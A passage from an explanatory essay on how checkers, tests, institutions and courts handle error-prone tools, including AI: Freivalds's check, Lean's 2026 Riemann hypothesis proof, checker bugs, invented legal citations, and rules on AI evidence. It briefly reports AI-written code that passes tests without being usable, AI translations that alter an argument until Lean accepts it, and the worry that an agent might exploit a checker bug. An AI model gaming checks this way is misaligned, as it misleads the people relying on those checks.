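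No practical amount of testing can show that failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently at the reliability that life-critical systems need. The same arithmetic applies to models. To show that agreed answers are wrong less than once in a million, the company would need to check about three million of them and find no errors.

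## Cheap rechecking, when testing an answer costs less than finding it

A company that can test each answer directly can throw away the ones that fail, so it doesn't need three million trial questions. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051. Someone who tries the primes in order will divide by 22 of them without success before reaching 83. But anyone who has the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication.

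A *checker* is a procedure that tests a given answer with much less work than finding it takes. Many ways of testing an answer don't qualify. Repeating a medical test takes as much work as the first test did, and Miller's exact primality test takes far longer than the randomized test whose answer it could confirm.

### Checking a matrix product

A *matrix* is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying matrices is one of the most common jobs computers do. For two matrices with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, the ordinary method takes about $n^3$ multiplications, because the product has $n^2$ entries and each one takes $n$ multiplications. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a much quicker way to test whether a matrix $C$ really is the product of $A$ and $B$:

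1. Pick a random list $r$ of $n$ zeros and ones.
2. Multiply $B$ by $r$, which gives a new list of $n$ numbers, and multiply $A$ by that list.
3. Multiply $C$ by $r$.
4. If the lists from steps 2 and 3 differ, $C$ is wrong. If they match, $C$ passes.

The check multiplies a matrix by a list three times, and each multiplication takes only about $n^2$ steps. A correct product always passes, because multiplying by $B$ and then by $A$ has the same effect as multiplying by their product, so the check can err only by passing a wrong product.

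Take these matrices, where the last entry of $C$ should be 50:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

| $r$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes, wrongly |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes, wrongly |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | wrong, correctly |
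| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | wrong, correctly |

At least half of the possible lists expose a mistake in the product. Suppose $C$ has a wrong entry in some column, and only that column's digit in the random list changes from 0 to 1. In the row with the wrong entry, this adds the correct entry to the result of step 2 and the wrong entry to the result of step 3. The two results can't match both before and after the change, so at least one of the two equally likely digits exposes the mistake. Each round therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, and 20 rounds with new random lists all miss it less than once in a million times.

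Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns each takes a trillion multiplications by the ordinary method. Checking the answer with twenty rounds of testing takes about six billion steps, or 0.6% as many.

Faster ways to multiply matrices exist, and many researchers expected someone to find one that needed hardly more than $n^2$ steps. Checking would then have had almost no speed advantage on very large matrices. In November 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the fastest possible method takes about $n^{2.25}$ steps. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that OpenAI also put the result into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI's paper gives a minimum of $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions for every size of matrix, not counting additions.

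This minimum gap grows slowly. At 10,000 rows, $n^{2.25}$ is ten times $n^2$, so an ideal multiplication method would take less work than 20 rounds of checking. The gap is much wider in practice because the programs people use are much slower than that ideal. OpenAI's theorem implies that no future method can close the gap for very large matrices.

### When the source of the answers is unreliable

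When a checker tests the answers, the reliability of their source hardly matters. If a supplier gets half of its matrix products wrong, fewer than one in a million of the products that pass 20 rounds of Freivalds's check will be wrong.

If the supplier is right only once in 1,000 attempts, about one in 1,000 accepted products could be wrong, because the check has so many more wrong products to catch. Ten more rounds bring the figure back to about one in a million. The poor supplier mainly costs time, since the user has to go through about 1,000 products to get a good one. (The supplier must not know the random lists in advance, or it could design a wrong product that passes.)

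A language model can supply answers in this way. If a task has a good checker, the model can make many attempts, and its error rate affects how many attempts it needs much more than whether the accepted answer is correct.

### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematical proof is the best example. Lean is a programming language for writing and checking mathematics. A proof in Lean is an object whose type has to match the statement it proves. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a rule that takes any such pair and swaps its parts. Long proofs combine millions of these pieces, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that every piece fits.

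Finding a proof can take people decades, but Lean's kernel only checks the steps it receives, so it doesn't matter whether they came from a careful mathematician or a language model that guesses. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", but Lean reports this, along with every assumption a theorem depends on.

### Checking 17 million lines in a day

Levent Alpöge's proof with Claude, which meant Miller's test no longer relied on an unproved assumption, also covers the original Riemann hypothesis. He released it on 20 November 2026. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, there was no paper, only a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading one line of the code per second without sleeping would take 197 days.

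The next day, the volunteers and experts who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four criteria:

1. The statement is correct. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. The code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did.
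3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. The communities put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted an exported copy, which contains only the raw proof. Any malicious code hidden in the original files could not affect them.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT had many of the results on the first evening. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists them:

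| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | all 175,187 files, one by one | accepted |
| nanoda, written independently in the language Rust | the exported proof | accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche, which comes with a proof of its own correctness | the exported proof | accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean | all 175,187 files, one by one | accepted, after a higher step limit for five files |

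Lean's own kernel runs on a single thread, so it was still checking the exported copy that evening. It too had accepted the copy by the time the communities published their statement. Anyone with a similar computer and about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the con-leche check in under four minutes.

Understanding the proof took longer than checking it. By 22 November Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the Lean proof with only about 76,000 lines. Six kernels accepted this version.

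### What people still have to read

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to judge whether the statement means what they intended. For the Riemann hypothesis this is fairly easy. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\ne -2,-4,-6,\ldots,\quad s\ne 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

where $\zeta$ is the zeta function, a function closely connected with the primes. It has no proper value at 1, so the statement leaves that point out.

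Even a short statement can contain a mistake. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean with "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers", but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. The resulting statement is false, so nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

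Some statements also take a long time to read. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. To be sure of what it proves, a reader has to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the proof itself is the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense, because a mistake in one of the groups would probably make the classification false.

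Buzzard also discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released together in autumn 2026. Around 45% came with some Lean code (his count of 290 papers would make it 40%). In about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

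OpenAI retracted three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that checking works, because if the errors had been distributed at random, there would still be about a one in five chance that none of the three papers was among the 290 with Lean code. A better reason to trust the checked theorems is that Lean's kernel would reject a proof with a sign error.

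A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. An AI that translates a written argument into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They also prove that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, as a faithful translation would require. If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, it is still true. But the check doesn't show that the written proof is correct, which matters to anyone who wants to learn from that proof or reuse part of it.

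### Bugs in the checkers

Checkers are programs too, and in 2026 people used AI to find bugs in several of them. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Mathematicians believe this is true, but nobody had proved it.

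The disproof was invalid. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition, so an author could use this gap to prove anything. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the Lean team published a fix within an hour of receiving a full report.

The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda. Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both bugs. Two checkers with different bugs will rarely accept the same faulty proof by chance, but someone who searches for a proof that exploits both bugs may find one. De Moura concludes that independent checkers still help, as long as people use current versions.

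Lawrence Paulson, who developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, was less impressed in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026). He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed, and compared the extra checking to towing a spare car that doesn't work either. Two days later, the Lean team had found several more bugs in the kernel with the help of a cybersecurity AI from OpenAI, and nanoda caught all of them. This only partly answers Paulson, because the bugs came from a deliberate search, not from proofs that anyone had relied on.

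*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical few-line proof as correct because of a fault outside the kernel, in how Lean handled pieces of text. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Alpöge's proof was written for. This is a good reason to run separate checkers on an exported copy of a proof, as the communities did.

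Lean's developers responded by adding four more checkers to the standard installation (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. Claude also wrote a proof that con-leche can never accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. Lean's own kernel checked that proof, which is slightly circular, and a bug in the software that runs con-leche could still cause an error. The developers therefore made a second version in Rust, which is unlikely to have the same bug.

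Some people worry that an AI agent might look for a bug in Lean instead of doing the hard work of finding a proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an agent do this unless someone had asked it to.

### Software tests

Most work has no checker as strong as Lean. Programmers usually check code with tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Suppose the tests for a program that recognises leap years cover 2023, 2024 and 2028. A program that accepts every year divisible by 4 passes all three but wrongly accepts 2100, which will not be a leap year.

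A failed software test, like a failed round of Miller–Rabin, proves that something is wrong, but a pass proves little. Unlike with Miller–Rabin, no theorem limits how often a bad program passes. Many of the missile-defence programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment passed 200 tests, then failed on some of the million cases that followed.

Tests also miss qualities that nobody wrote a test for. In August 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at 18 tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to use. It often lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own, or was hard to maintain.

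METR later asked maintainers of such projects to review code that models from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written and that had passed a well-known set of tests. In March 2026 it reported that the maintainers would have rejected about half of it. Current models are better, and a maintainer can reject code that gives the right answers. But in both cases, a user who read the test score as the share of usable programs would have been badly misled.

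### Invented citations

Parts of checking a legal citation are slow, but anyone can now find out in seconds whether the cited case exists. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers for submitting a document full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that looks up a citation, and a version for developers that checks every citation in a document against a set of more than 18 million citations.

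Despite this, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had recorded 2,334 court cases with invented material by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represent themselves, but Hicks notes that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a pace of about 200 for the whole quarter, though late additions may raise that. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. The database cannot show what share of AI-assisted filings contain made-up material. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it leaves out the wider set of fake citations, and presumably some escape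 notice.

Checking whether a real case supports the point a lawyer cites it for takes much longer than checking that the case exists, because somebody has to read it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

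Scientists also cite works that do not exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 such citations. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. The study shows that it is possible to check whether references exist at this scale, but authors and publishers often don't do it.

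### Whether people check

An easy check helps only if somebody does it. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults. When Google showed them an AI-written summary, they clicked on one of its sources in only about 1% of visits. Many of these searches were probably too trivial to check, so the figure doesn't show what people do when much depends on the answer.

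Experiments with professionals are more worrying. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The radiologists could have checked every suggestion by looking at the image. When the suggestion was right, they chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time, and the most experienced 45%.

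Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar effect the same year with management consultants. On a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Neither experiment used today's models. More accurate models would make fewer mistakes, but people might become less alert to the ones that remain.

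### What checking costs

Checking AI output uses up some of the time that AI saves. In a survey that the software company Workday published in January 2026, employees estimated that they lost nearly 40% of the time they saved with AI to correcting, rewriting and verifying its output. The figure doesn't separate time spent checking the output from time spent fixing it.

People are not very good at such estimates. In an early 2025 experiment, METR had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, so checking was only part of the reason for the slowdown.

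With newer tools in late 2025, programmers from the same group took about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error included no gain. METR warned that some programmers had become unwilling to work without AI, so the result probably understates the benefit.

Suppose a task takes $f$ minutes without AI, getting an answer from a model takes $g$ minutes, and checking it takes $c$ minutes. If a share $q$ of the answers fail the check and the user then does the task without AI, the average time is $g+c+qf$. Using the model saves time when

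$$q < 1-\frac{g+c}{f}$$

If a task takes an hour without the model, and the model's answer takes 5 minutes to get and 20 to check, using the model saves time on average even if 58% of its answers fail. If checking takes 50 minutes, it saves time only if fewer than about 8% fail.

A lawyer can look up a case in seconds to confirm that it exists, so the check makes sense at almost any error rate. But reading ten long judgments to confirm one paragraph may take longer than writing the paragraph without AI.

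## Whether these properties explain what society accepts

Known error rates, calibrated probabilities, independent errors and easy checks all make a fallible tool safer to use, but they may not be why people accept it. If they were, people should accept tools with these properties and reject tools without them, but both predictions have apparent exceptions.

### Dropping the better forecaster

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that simple formulas often predict better than experts. Paul Meehl reviewed 20 comparisons in 1954, and a later analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour found that the formulas had an average advantage of 10%. Many professionals still trusted their own judgment, and Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) investigated why in *Algorithm Aversion*.

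In their first experiment, 361 people played a business school's admissions officer. They read real past students' applications and predicted each student's percentile rank among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the right answer after each one. Others made 15 predictions themselves, or did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students.

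The model's predictions were off by 22 percentiles on average, and the participants' by 27. Yet participants who had seen the model's predictions were much less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's. The participants' own larger mistakes hardly affected their confidence in themselves.

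Four more experiments gave similar results. In two of them, people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In another, the alternative to the model was a stranger's predictions, so vanity can't fully explain the results. Even people who had seen the model do better tended to avoid it, although in one of the smaller experiments that result could have been due to chance.

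This counts against the idea that people will accept a tool if they know its error rate. But the participants had watched 15 misses, and nobody had told them that the model's average error was 22 and a person's was 27. The model also wasn't very good. It came within five percentiles of the truth, close enough to earn a bonus, less than one time in five.

Later work limits the finding. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to estimate a person's weight from a photograph or to predict how popular a song would be. People relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. They hadn't seen the algorithm fail, which may explain why the result differs from the earlier one. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgment, and professional forecasters relied less on the advice, which made them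 less accurate.

Some control over the result also seems to help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) reports follow-up work in which people were willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A radiologist who can overrule an AI program's risk score has this kind of control.

### Fifty years of bite marks

Bite-mark comparison is the clearest case of a tool that courts accepted without these properties. A dentist compares marks on a victim's skin with a suspect's teeth and gives an opinion on whether they match. *Once Bitten, Courts Aren’t Shy About Using Bitemark Testimony Again and Again* (Morgan, 2024) traces its use in American trials to a California case from 1975. That court recognised that the injury was unusually clear, but later courts relied on its decision when they admitted much poorer marks. Nobody knows how many cases have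 involved bite marks or how often the dentists were wrong, but at least 27 wrongful convictions involved mistaken comparisons.

Agreement between experts did not protect against error. Four dentists agreed that the serial killer Ted Bundy could have left a bite on one victim, and their evidence made bite-mark comparison famous. All four later contributed to wrongful convictions in other cases.

In 2016 President Obama's council of science advisers (PCAST) reviewed bite-mark analysis and several similar methods. Its report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, argues that when a method depends on an examiner's judgment, the only way to learn its error rate is to test many examiners on many samples whose origin the researchers know. Experience, certificates and agreement within the profession cannot replace such tests. This seems right, because an examiner can work for thirty years without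 finding out which matches were false.

The council collected the figures that existed:

| Method | Errors | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | 1 in 604 in an FBI study, 1 in 24 in another laboratory's | prints from different people that examiners matched |
| Bullets and cartridge cases | 1 in 66 | ammunition matched to the wrong gun |
| Bite marks | typically more than 1 in 10 | bites matched to the wrong teeth |
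| Hair under a microscope | 9 in 80 | reported matches that DNA later disproved |

The hair figure isn't comparable with the others. It is the share of positive results that were wrong, so it depends on how often investigators already had the right person.

PCAST later asked for any suitable studies it had missed, and the US Department of Justice provided none. Judges mostly kept admitting the same kinds of evidence. Most still allow fingerprint evidence, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Post-PCAST Court Decisions Assessing the Admissibility of Forensic Science Evidence*. Many stopped firearms examiners from claiming complete certainty, and courts have since kept admitting the examiners' evidence because of new studies of the kind PCAST wanted. In 2020 a New Jersey appeal court observed that no American court had ever excluded expert evidence on bite marks. In 2024, as Morgan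 notes, Texas was still the only place in the country that barred it.

Courts have recently become much less tolerant of old convictions based on bite-mark evidence. In June 2026 Louisiana's Supreme Court unanimously upheld a decision to overturn the 1998 murder conviction of Jimmie Duncan, who had been on death row (Webster, 2026, *Louisiana Supreme Court Frees Death Row Prisoner*). *A 1989 Eugene murder conviction relied on junk science* (Wilson, 2026) reports another release in Oregon the following month. In September a federal judge in Alabama called bite-mark analysis "grossly unreliable" and threw out Charles McCrory's 1985 conviction. McCrory was still in prison five weeks later because the state had asked the judge to reconsider (Segura and Smith, 2026, *Prosecutors Want to Keep a Man in Prison for His Wife’s Murder*).

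Precedent explains part of the delay. In 2023 a federal appeals court refused to overturn a conviction based on a bite mark, partly because it reasoned that doing so would mean most convictions involving forensic evidence could never be final. That reason for keeping a verdict doesn't depend on how often the method is right.

However, bite-mark evidence is a weaker counterexample than it looks. PCAST found that forensic examiners had sometimes told juries that they were 100% certain or that their error rate was essentially zero. A juror who believed this wasn't knowingly tolerating mistakes. People can accept a tool because they wrongly think it has a known, tiny error rate, and bite marks kept this reputation until DNA tests began to clear people they had helped convict. Judges have less of an excuse, at least since 2009, when a major scientific review pointed out that nobody had measured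 the error rate.

DNA analysis fits the original idea well. Courts first hailed it as infallible, although early laboratories had no consistent rules for deciding whether two samples matched. A New York court's refusal to admit DNA evidence in a 1989 case led scientists to develop reliable procedures and ways to calculate the probability of a chance match. DNA analysis then became the standard for judging the other methods.

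### Risks that people choose and risks that they dread

Researchers who study risk have a different explanation for what people accept. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with estimates of their benefits in money. He assumed that society had settled on roughly the balance it wanted. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity that was twice as useful could be eight times as dangerous. (Other researchers fitted curves to the same data in a different way and got quite different powers, so the cube isn't a law of nature.)

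In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 residents of Eugene, Oregon, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to describe each risk on nine scales. Participants would accept more risk from more beneficial activities, as Starr had found. They would also accept more risk when it was voluntary, familiar, controllable and well understood. They rated nuclear power among the riskiest items on the list and saw little benefit in it, even though engineers had published detailed estimates of the probability of an accident.

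The participants also thought many existing risks were too high. This undermines Starr's method, because people may live with a risk without having agreed to it.

Dread and familiarity help explain why most people forgive a wrong rain forecast but would not forgive a wrong dose of medicine. They don't explain why cryptographers trust the Miller–Rabin primality test, which most people who depend on it have never heard of. A small group of experts accepted the test on everyone else's behalf, partly because of its error bound. Starr's account also fits bite-mark evidence poorly, because his figures compare benefits and risks for society as a whole, whereas the jurors who trusted the dentists faced no danger of going to prison.

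### When three warnings in four are false

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the public can easily tell when no tornado arrives. If errors destroy trust, we would expect people in places with more false alarms to ignore more warnings.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found signs of this in 2009, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for other influences on casualties, they found that tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people in areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. In 2015 Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported further evidence from a telephone survey. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter, although their beliefs about the false alarm rate bore little relation to the real one.

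JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues disagreed in 2019, after four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The actual false alarm rate in a person's county didn't predict whether they would take shelter. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they would.

The studies measured different things. Deaths are better evidence of behaviour than survey answers, but counties with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that the researchers didn't account for. It is also unclear how the false alarm rate could guide residents' decisions when they misjudge it, unless they are influenced by a vague memory of sirens that no tornado followed. At most, false alarms make some people respond less to warnings. They haven't led the public to demand an end to the warnings, probably because half an hour in a basement is a minor inconvenience compared with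 being caught by a tornado.

### How institutions turn an error rate into permission

Few people look up a tool's error rate before they use it. They usually rely on an institution that has already decided how much error to allow.

A technical standard can turn an allowed error into a simple pass or fail. American inspectors check a petrol pump by drawing five gallons into a measuring can. A pump already in service passes if it is off by no more than six cubic inches, about half of one per cent. A driver who sees the inspector's sticker doesn't need to know this figure. The US standard for prime numbers similarly converts a target error probability into a number of test rounds.

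Licensing also gives somebody the power to refuse a tool. Aviation regulators require that any failure that would destroy an airliner be extremely improbable, which they interpret as about one in a billion per hour of flight. Manufacturers can estimate this probability for mechanical parts and combinations of parts. They can't measure it for software, so regulators set no failure rate for software but require strict procedures for writing and testing it. Passengers fly on airliners approved this way, which shows that institutions sometimes grant permission without an error rate when nobody can supply one.

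Liability law decides who pays when a permitted tool goes wrong. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if

$$B < PL$$

where $B$ is the cost of a precaution, $P$ is the probability of the accident it would prevent and $L$ is the loss. Suppose a company's chatbot gives a customer a wrong answer 1% of the time, and a wrong answer costs $2,000. The expected loss is $20 per answer. If a person could catch the mistakes for $5 per answer, the company would be negligent not to pay for this. If checking cost $50, it wouldn't be. Courts rarely do the sum so literally, but the formula shows why the error rate and the cost of checking matter together.

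A business can't escape this by blaming the tool. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had received false information from its chatbot about discounts for bereaved travellers.

Insurance turns an uncertain loss into a regular price. To set that price, insurers need an estimate of how often claims will occur and some assurance that they won't all occur at once. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 claim. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, costing $10 million. If the claims are independent, the number will usually be between 80 and 120. But if all the firms use the same language model and one fault affects them all, the insurer might pay nothing for 99 years and $1 billion in the next. The average annual cost is the same, but few insurers could survive a year in which every firm makes a claim.

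Insurers worry about this. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies, though AIG had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses caused at once by one AI provider's mistake. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

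Other insurers have started to sell cover for AI errors. A policy from Armilla, available through Lloyd's of London since 2025, can pay out if a chatbot becomes less accurate than it was at the start, for example if its share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy needs an initial measurement, so it gives the customer a reason to establish the error rate, but it doesn't require that rate to be low.

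### What American courts ask of AI evidence

Courts already have a rule that mentions error rates. In the 1993 case *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, the US Supreme Court told federal judges to examine whether an expert's method is scientifically valid. It suggested considering, among other things, whether anyone had tested the method, whether other scientists had reviewed it, and its known or potential error rate. Judges don't have to use any of these factors, and the Court set no maximum error rate. State courts can use other tests, and some still ask mainly whether specialists accept the method. Bite-mark comparison can easily pass that test if the specialists are the dentists who do it.

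Federal Rule 702 now requires the side that calls an expert to show that the expert's method is more likely than not reliable. The rule covers an AI system that an expert relies on. But Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes law professor Jeffrey Bellin's finding that no rule squarely prevents a police officer who isn't an expert from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

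A committee of judges and lawyers proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. It would have applied the standards for experts to "machine-generated" evidence that no expert presents. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments on the proposal. Many critics thought the term "machine-generated" covered too much. According to Williams's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026), the Justice Department considered the rule unnecessary because it believed Rule 702 already applied to AI evidence.

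The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026 but did not put it forward. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the new draft, which covers only artificial intelligence. Anyone who wants to use an AI system's output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, and the explanatory note gives the example of convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

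The note also tells judges assessing such tests to consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone validated the system in similar circumstances, whether outsiders have evaluated it and whether someone can reproduce the output. The first two questions concern the reference population. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, but an expert may overcome this by describing the system's training and showing that it rarely errs.

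Under this draft, a measured error rate could make up for a lack of explanation, which would be a large concession to machine learning. The draft sets no maximum rate, and neither do Wilson and Jungner's principles for medical screening. A single maximum would make little sense for both a parking dispute and a murder trial.

The rule may never take effect. The committee planned a symposium for October 2026 to ask whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

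### Permission for one task at a time

More than a billion people use AI, but no institution has given general permission to act on what language models write. Different authorities decide about different tasks, and their decisions vary widely. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI systems from providing psychotherapy. Five months later, Utah began a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic renews some common prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

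Utah's trial combines most of the institutional methods. The company told regulators that its system's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. The trial excludes riskier drugs such as strong painkillers, and the company bought malpractice insurance for the system.

The published figure is less useful than it sounds, because urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription, and a plan can match a doctor's and still be wrong. The 250 checks are better evidence because they use actual renewals. But even if doctors found no mistakes in them, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2%.

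Public acceptance of AI also depends on the task. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about three quarters of American adults thought AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather. Nearly as many thought it should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. A lower error rate would probably change few minds about religious advice, since it is hard to say what would count as an error.

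Where people do compare error rates, they seem to demand more of machines. In 2023 Anders Lenskjold and colleagues surveyed the staff of a Copenhagen radiology department after an AI program had misjudged an X-ray of a knee. On average, the staff would accept an error rate of 11.3% from a human but only 6.8% from AI. The survey covered only one department and one fairly harmless kind of mistake. The stricter limit could reflect prejudice, or sensible caution about a program that might repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

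Knowing a program's error rate can also change whom people blame. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to imagine being jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. When an AI program had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it, about 73% sided with the patient. When participants also learned that half of the program's alarms were false, that share fell to about 49%. The high rate of false alarms made it seem more reasonable for the radiologist to have ignored the program.

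## Whether relying on a fallible tool gives knowledge

Regulators and courts can permit people to act on a tool's answers without deciding whether those people know the answers to be true. Philosophers disagree about whether that is good enough. For language models, the case for reliance has three steps:

1. People may rely on an output if they know its chance of being wrong and that chance is small enough for the stakes.
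2. In some workflows, the outputs of language models meet this condition.
3. In those workflows, people may therefore rely on them.

A workflow is the whole procedure around the model, including which questions people ask, how they filter the answers and what they do with doubtful ones. The conclusion follows from the two premises, but philosophers have questioned both.

### Proofs that mathematicians refuse

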